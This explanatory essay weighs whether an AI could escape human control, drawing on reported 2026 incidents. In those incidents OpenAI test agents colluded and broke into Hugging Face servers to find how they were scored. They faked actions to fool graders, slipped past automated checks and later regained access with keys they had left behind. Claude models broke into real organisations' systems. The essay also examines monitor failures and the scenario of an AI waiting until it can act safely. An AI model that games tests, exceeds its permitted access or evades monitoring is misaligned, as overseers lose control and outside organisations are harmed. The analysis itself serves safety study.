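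Another participant in these discussions said that each method of attack works on only some machines, so an AI would have to make many conspicuous attempts. That is still true. The participant also expected most systems to be safe from remote attack within ten years, but the October 2026 attacks through flaws in PHP show that this was far too optimistic.

Kruel's point about unsuitable hardware still partly holds, because a large model runs very slowly when split across home computers. An intruder who instead occupied one eight-chip machine in a data centre for a year would cost its owner about $210,000 in lost rent. The owner would have a good reason to investigate, unless demand for AI had fallen below supply and the machine would have been idle anyway.

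Controlling someone else's computer takes much less hardware than running a frontier model on it. An AI can keep running on its developer's machines and send commands to other computers over the internet, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

### The break-ins of 2026

OpenAI was testing how well agents running on two of its models could exploit software flaws, and had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks. The agents were supposed to work separately, but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them had communicated through a service meant only to supply software. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. They were mainly looking for information about how OpenAI scored the test, so that they could cheat.

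OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of copies of these agents at once, so they did not have to recruit outside helpers. One agent assigned work to hundreds of others, and some gave up their chance of completing their own tasks to run risky experiments for the group. According to OpenAI, the agents took less than 13 hours to get from running commands on a single Hugging Face server to administrator-level control of several groups of servers.

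Hugging Face was the first to detect the attack, through a monitoring system that uses AI to sort security alerts. It locked the agents out on 13 July, two days after they first ran commands on its servers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) correctly described the attacker as a system of autonomous AI agents, but the company could not identify the model behind it. Hugging Face could protect its own servers, but only OpenAI could stop the agents, and OpenAI did not connect them with the attack until 20 July.

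OpenAI had received earlier warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool reported unusual activity, which staff traced to agents in the same kind of test, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after an outage, staff discovered that agents had gained administrator control of the software service. Staff took the service offline and blocked the route the agents had used. They resumed testing two days later, and the agents found another route.

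Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI disclosed the attack. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. The January break-in that Anthropic found only in August was a fourth. In all four, the model was falsely told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access.

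| Models | What they reached | Who noticed, and when | Tried to hide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents, 11–13 July | 41 Hugging Face servers, passwords and keys, four private code collections | Hugging Face, within about two days | Yes, mostly from automated checks |
| OpenAI agents, 19 July | OpenAI's own research computers | OpenAI, the same day | Not part of the outside investigation |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A company's database, including several hundred rows of live data | Anthropic, in a July review | No |
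| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 systems that installed its malicious software, and a security company's database | The site hosting the software removed it after about an hour; Anthropic found the case in July | No |
| Internal Claude research model | One company's online application | Anthropic, in the July review | No |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6, January | Other organisations' systems | Anthropic, about seven months later | No |

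The earliest of the three cases from the July review dated from April, so Anthropic took up to three months to find them. Two of the three victims had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic had not yet managed to reach the third. A fast-moving attack by hundreds of agents was therefore easier to detect than a single model working for a day. Separately, AISI reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during tests in which it was deliberately given access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

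OpenAI's agents often wrote in their reasoning about getting past automated checks, but very rarely about avoiding detection by people. Some attached harmless-sounding descriptions to malicious files. About 7% of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined contained faked actions, in which the agent appeared to run one command but ran another. All the examples they found were small tests intended to fool the program that the agents thought would score them. A few agents considered telling a human what was going on, but none did.

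An AI can escape detection without trying to. Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to conceal its actions, but when it tested new monitoring software on the Mythos 5 case, the software missed the attack. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, which led the software to classify the attack as causing no real harm.

None of these break-ins appears to have given an AI a lasting place to run outside its developer's control. OpenAI's agents left small control programs on Hugging Face's servers, but the models themselves ran on OpenAI's machines, and Hugging Face removed the programs. When Hugging Face cancelled the stolen credentials, some of the remaining agents took the error messages for a temporary fault and waited. Anthropic found that Claude had not copied itself out in any of the first three cases.

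However, the earlier agents had left keys and code in storage. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found these and used them to regain administrator control. In Kruel's time, some people worried that an AI would leave behind programs that could rebuild it after a shutdown. The keys and code could not do that, but they saved the later agents a lot of work.

### Help from people

An AI with human helpers would need fewer skills, because people can open accounts, sign contracts and plug in machines. But it would have to pay, persuade or deceive them, and any of them could reveal what it was doing. Kruel argued that running a company takes a lot of time and contact with real people, and that an AI could not build a new Intel or Apple over a few years without its creators noticing. That seems right for a chip factory but is less convincing for small jobs, because someone who rents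 a server for a stranger may never learn what it is for.

Models are getting better at persuasion. AISI found that larger models were better at changing people's political views in conversation, and that extra training could make a small model about as persuasive as a much larger one. But changing someone's opinion is easier than getting them to take a risk. One of OpenAI's agents considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to private data and consulted the other agents, but one of them vetoed the idea as manipulation of a real person, so they did not try it.

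An AI's own developer would be its most useful helper. A company that can sell a model's work will run it on as many machines as customers will pay for, so the AI would not need to deceive anyone or steal anything. Customers also give AI control over money. AISI examined more than 1,000 tools that connect AI agents to financial services and found that new ones increasingly let agents make transfers and trades as well as read data. An AI that obtained computers and money in these ways would leave nothing suspicious to detect.

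A developer can also change its mind about using a model. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, along with models derived from it. It could do this because it still controlled the computers they ran on.

### Whether an AI could wait until it was safe to act

Kruel's critics answered the claim that people would notice by arguing that an AI expecting this would behave well while it was weak and do nothing alarming until people could no longer stop it. Kruel objected that developers would keep examining an AI's goals, and that the AI could not lie if they could inspect its algorithms.

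Developers can inspect every number in a model, but they can't reliably infer its intentions from them. When Anthropic examined Mythos 5's internal activity, it found only weak evidence on whether the model's statements about being in a simulation matched its internal state.

Kruel also objected that his critics assumed the ability they were trying to prove. An AI that could hide a worldwide plan from everybody would already be extraordinarily powerful, and they had not explained how it got that way. This is a good objection to stories about secret companies and hidden factories. To build something unnoticed, an AI has to know what people are watching, and OpenAI's agents got this badly wrong. They spent days looking for ways to fool a check of their records that OpenAI was not using, even though they had already worked out how to produce the correct answers and would have earned full marks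 by submitting them.

Secrecy also gets harder as the number of copies grows. If each of 1,200 copies independently had a one in 1,000 chance of exposing the plan, the probability of exposure would be about 70%.

Waiting requires much less ability than building in secret. An AI only has to recognise that this is a bad time to act and keep doing its job, while its developer supplies more computers for ordinary commercial reasons. The critics' answer is therefore not circular if the AI gains power by being useful. But developers replace their models every few months, and a model that waits may be switched off before its chance comes. This weakens the critics' answer unless the model expects its successor to have the same aims.

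### Which limits depend on people

Identity checks, rental contracts and decisions about where to use a model all depend on human consent. They can work well, but they fail if people are deceived or agree to help. Other protections depend on somebody being alert. Attackers spread through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes on any day.

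*Why AI may not foom* argued that careful planning could fairly easily keep an AI that was not yet superintelligent from getting more hardware, because only one of several safeguards has to work. Three independent safeguards that each fail 10% of the time will all fail together only once in 1,000. But OpenAI's safeguards were not independent, because the service that supplied software to the agents also gave them a way to communicate and a route to the internet. If all three safeguards depend on one service that fails 10% of the time, they fail together one time in ten. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported in September that AI companies could no longer guarantee that agents would stay inside their test environments.

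Monitoring can fail in the same way. The agents that broke into OpenAI's own systems could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from its security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

The physical limits are chips, memory, electricity and the time signals take to travel between machines. An AI can't remove these limits by persuading people, but they still leave room for tens of millions of agents. Below that number, an AI is held back mostly because other people own the machines and can switch them off. Carrier was right that an AI depends on servers that people can destroy, but they have to know which servers it is using.
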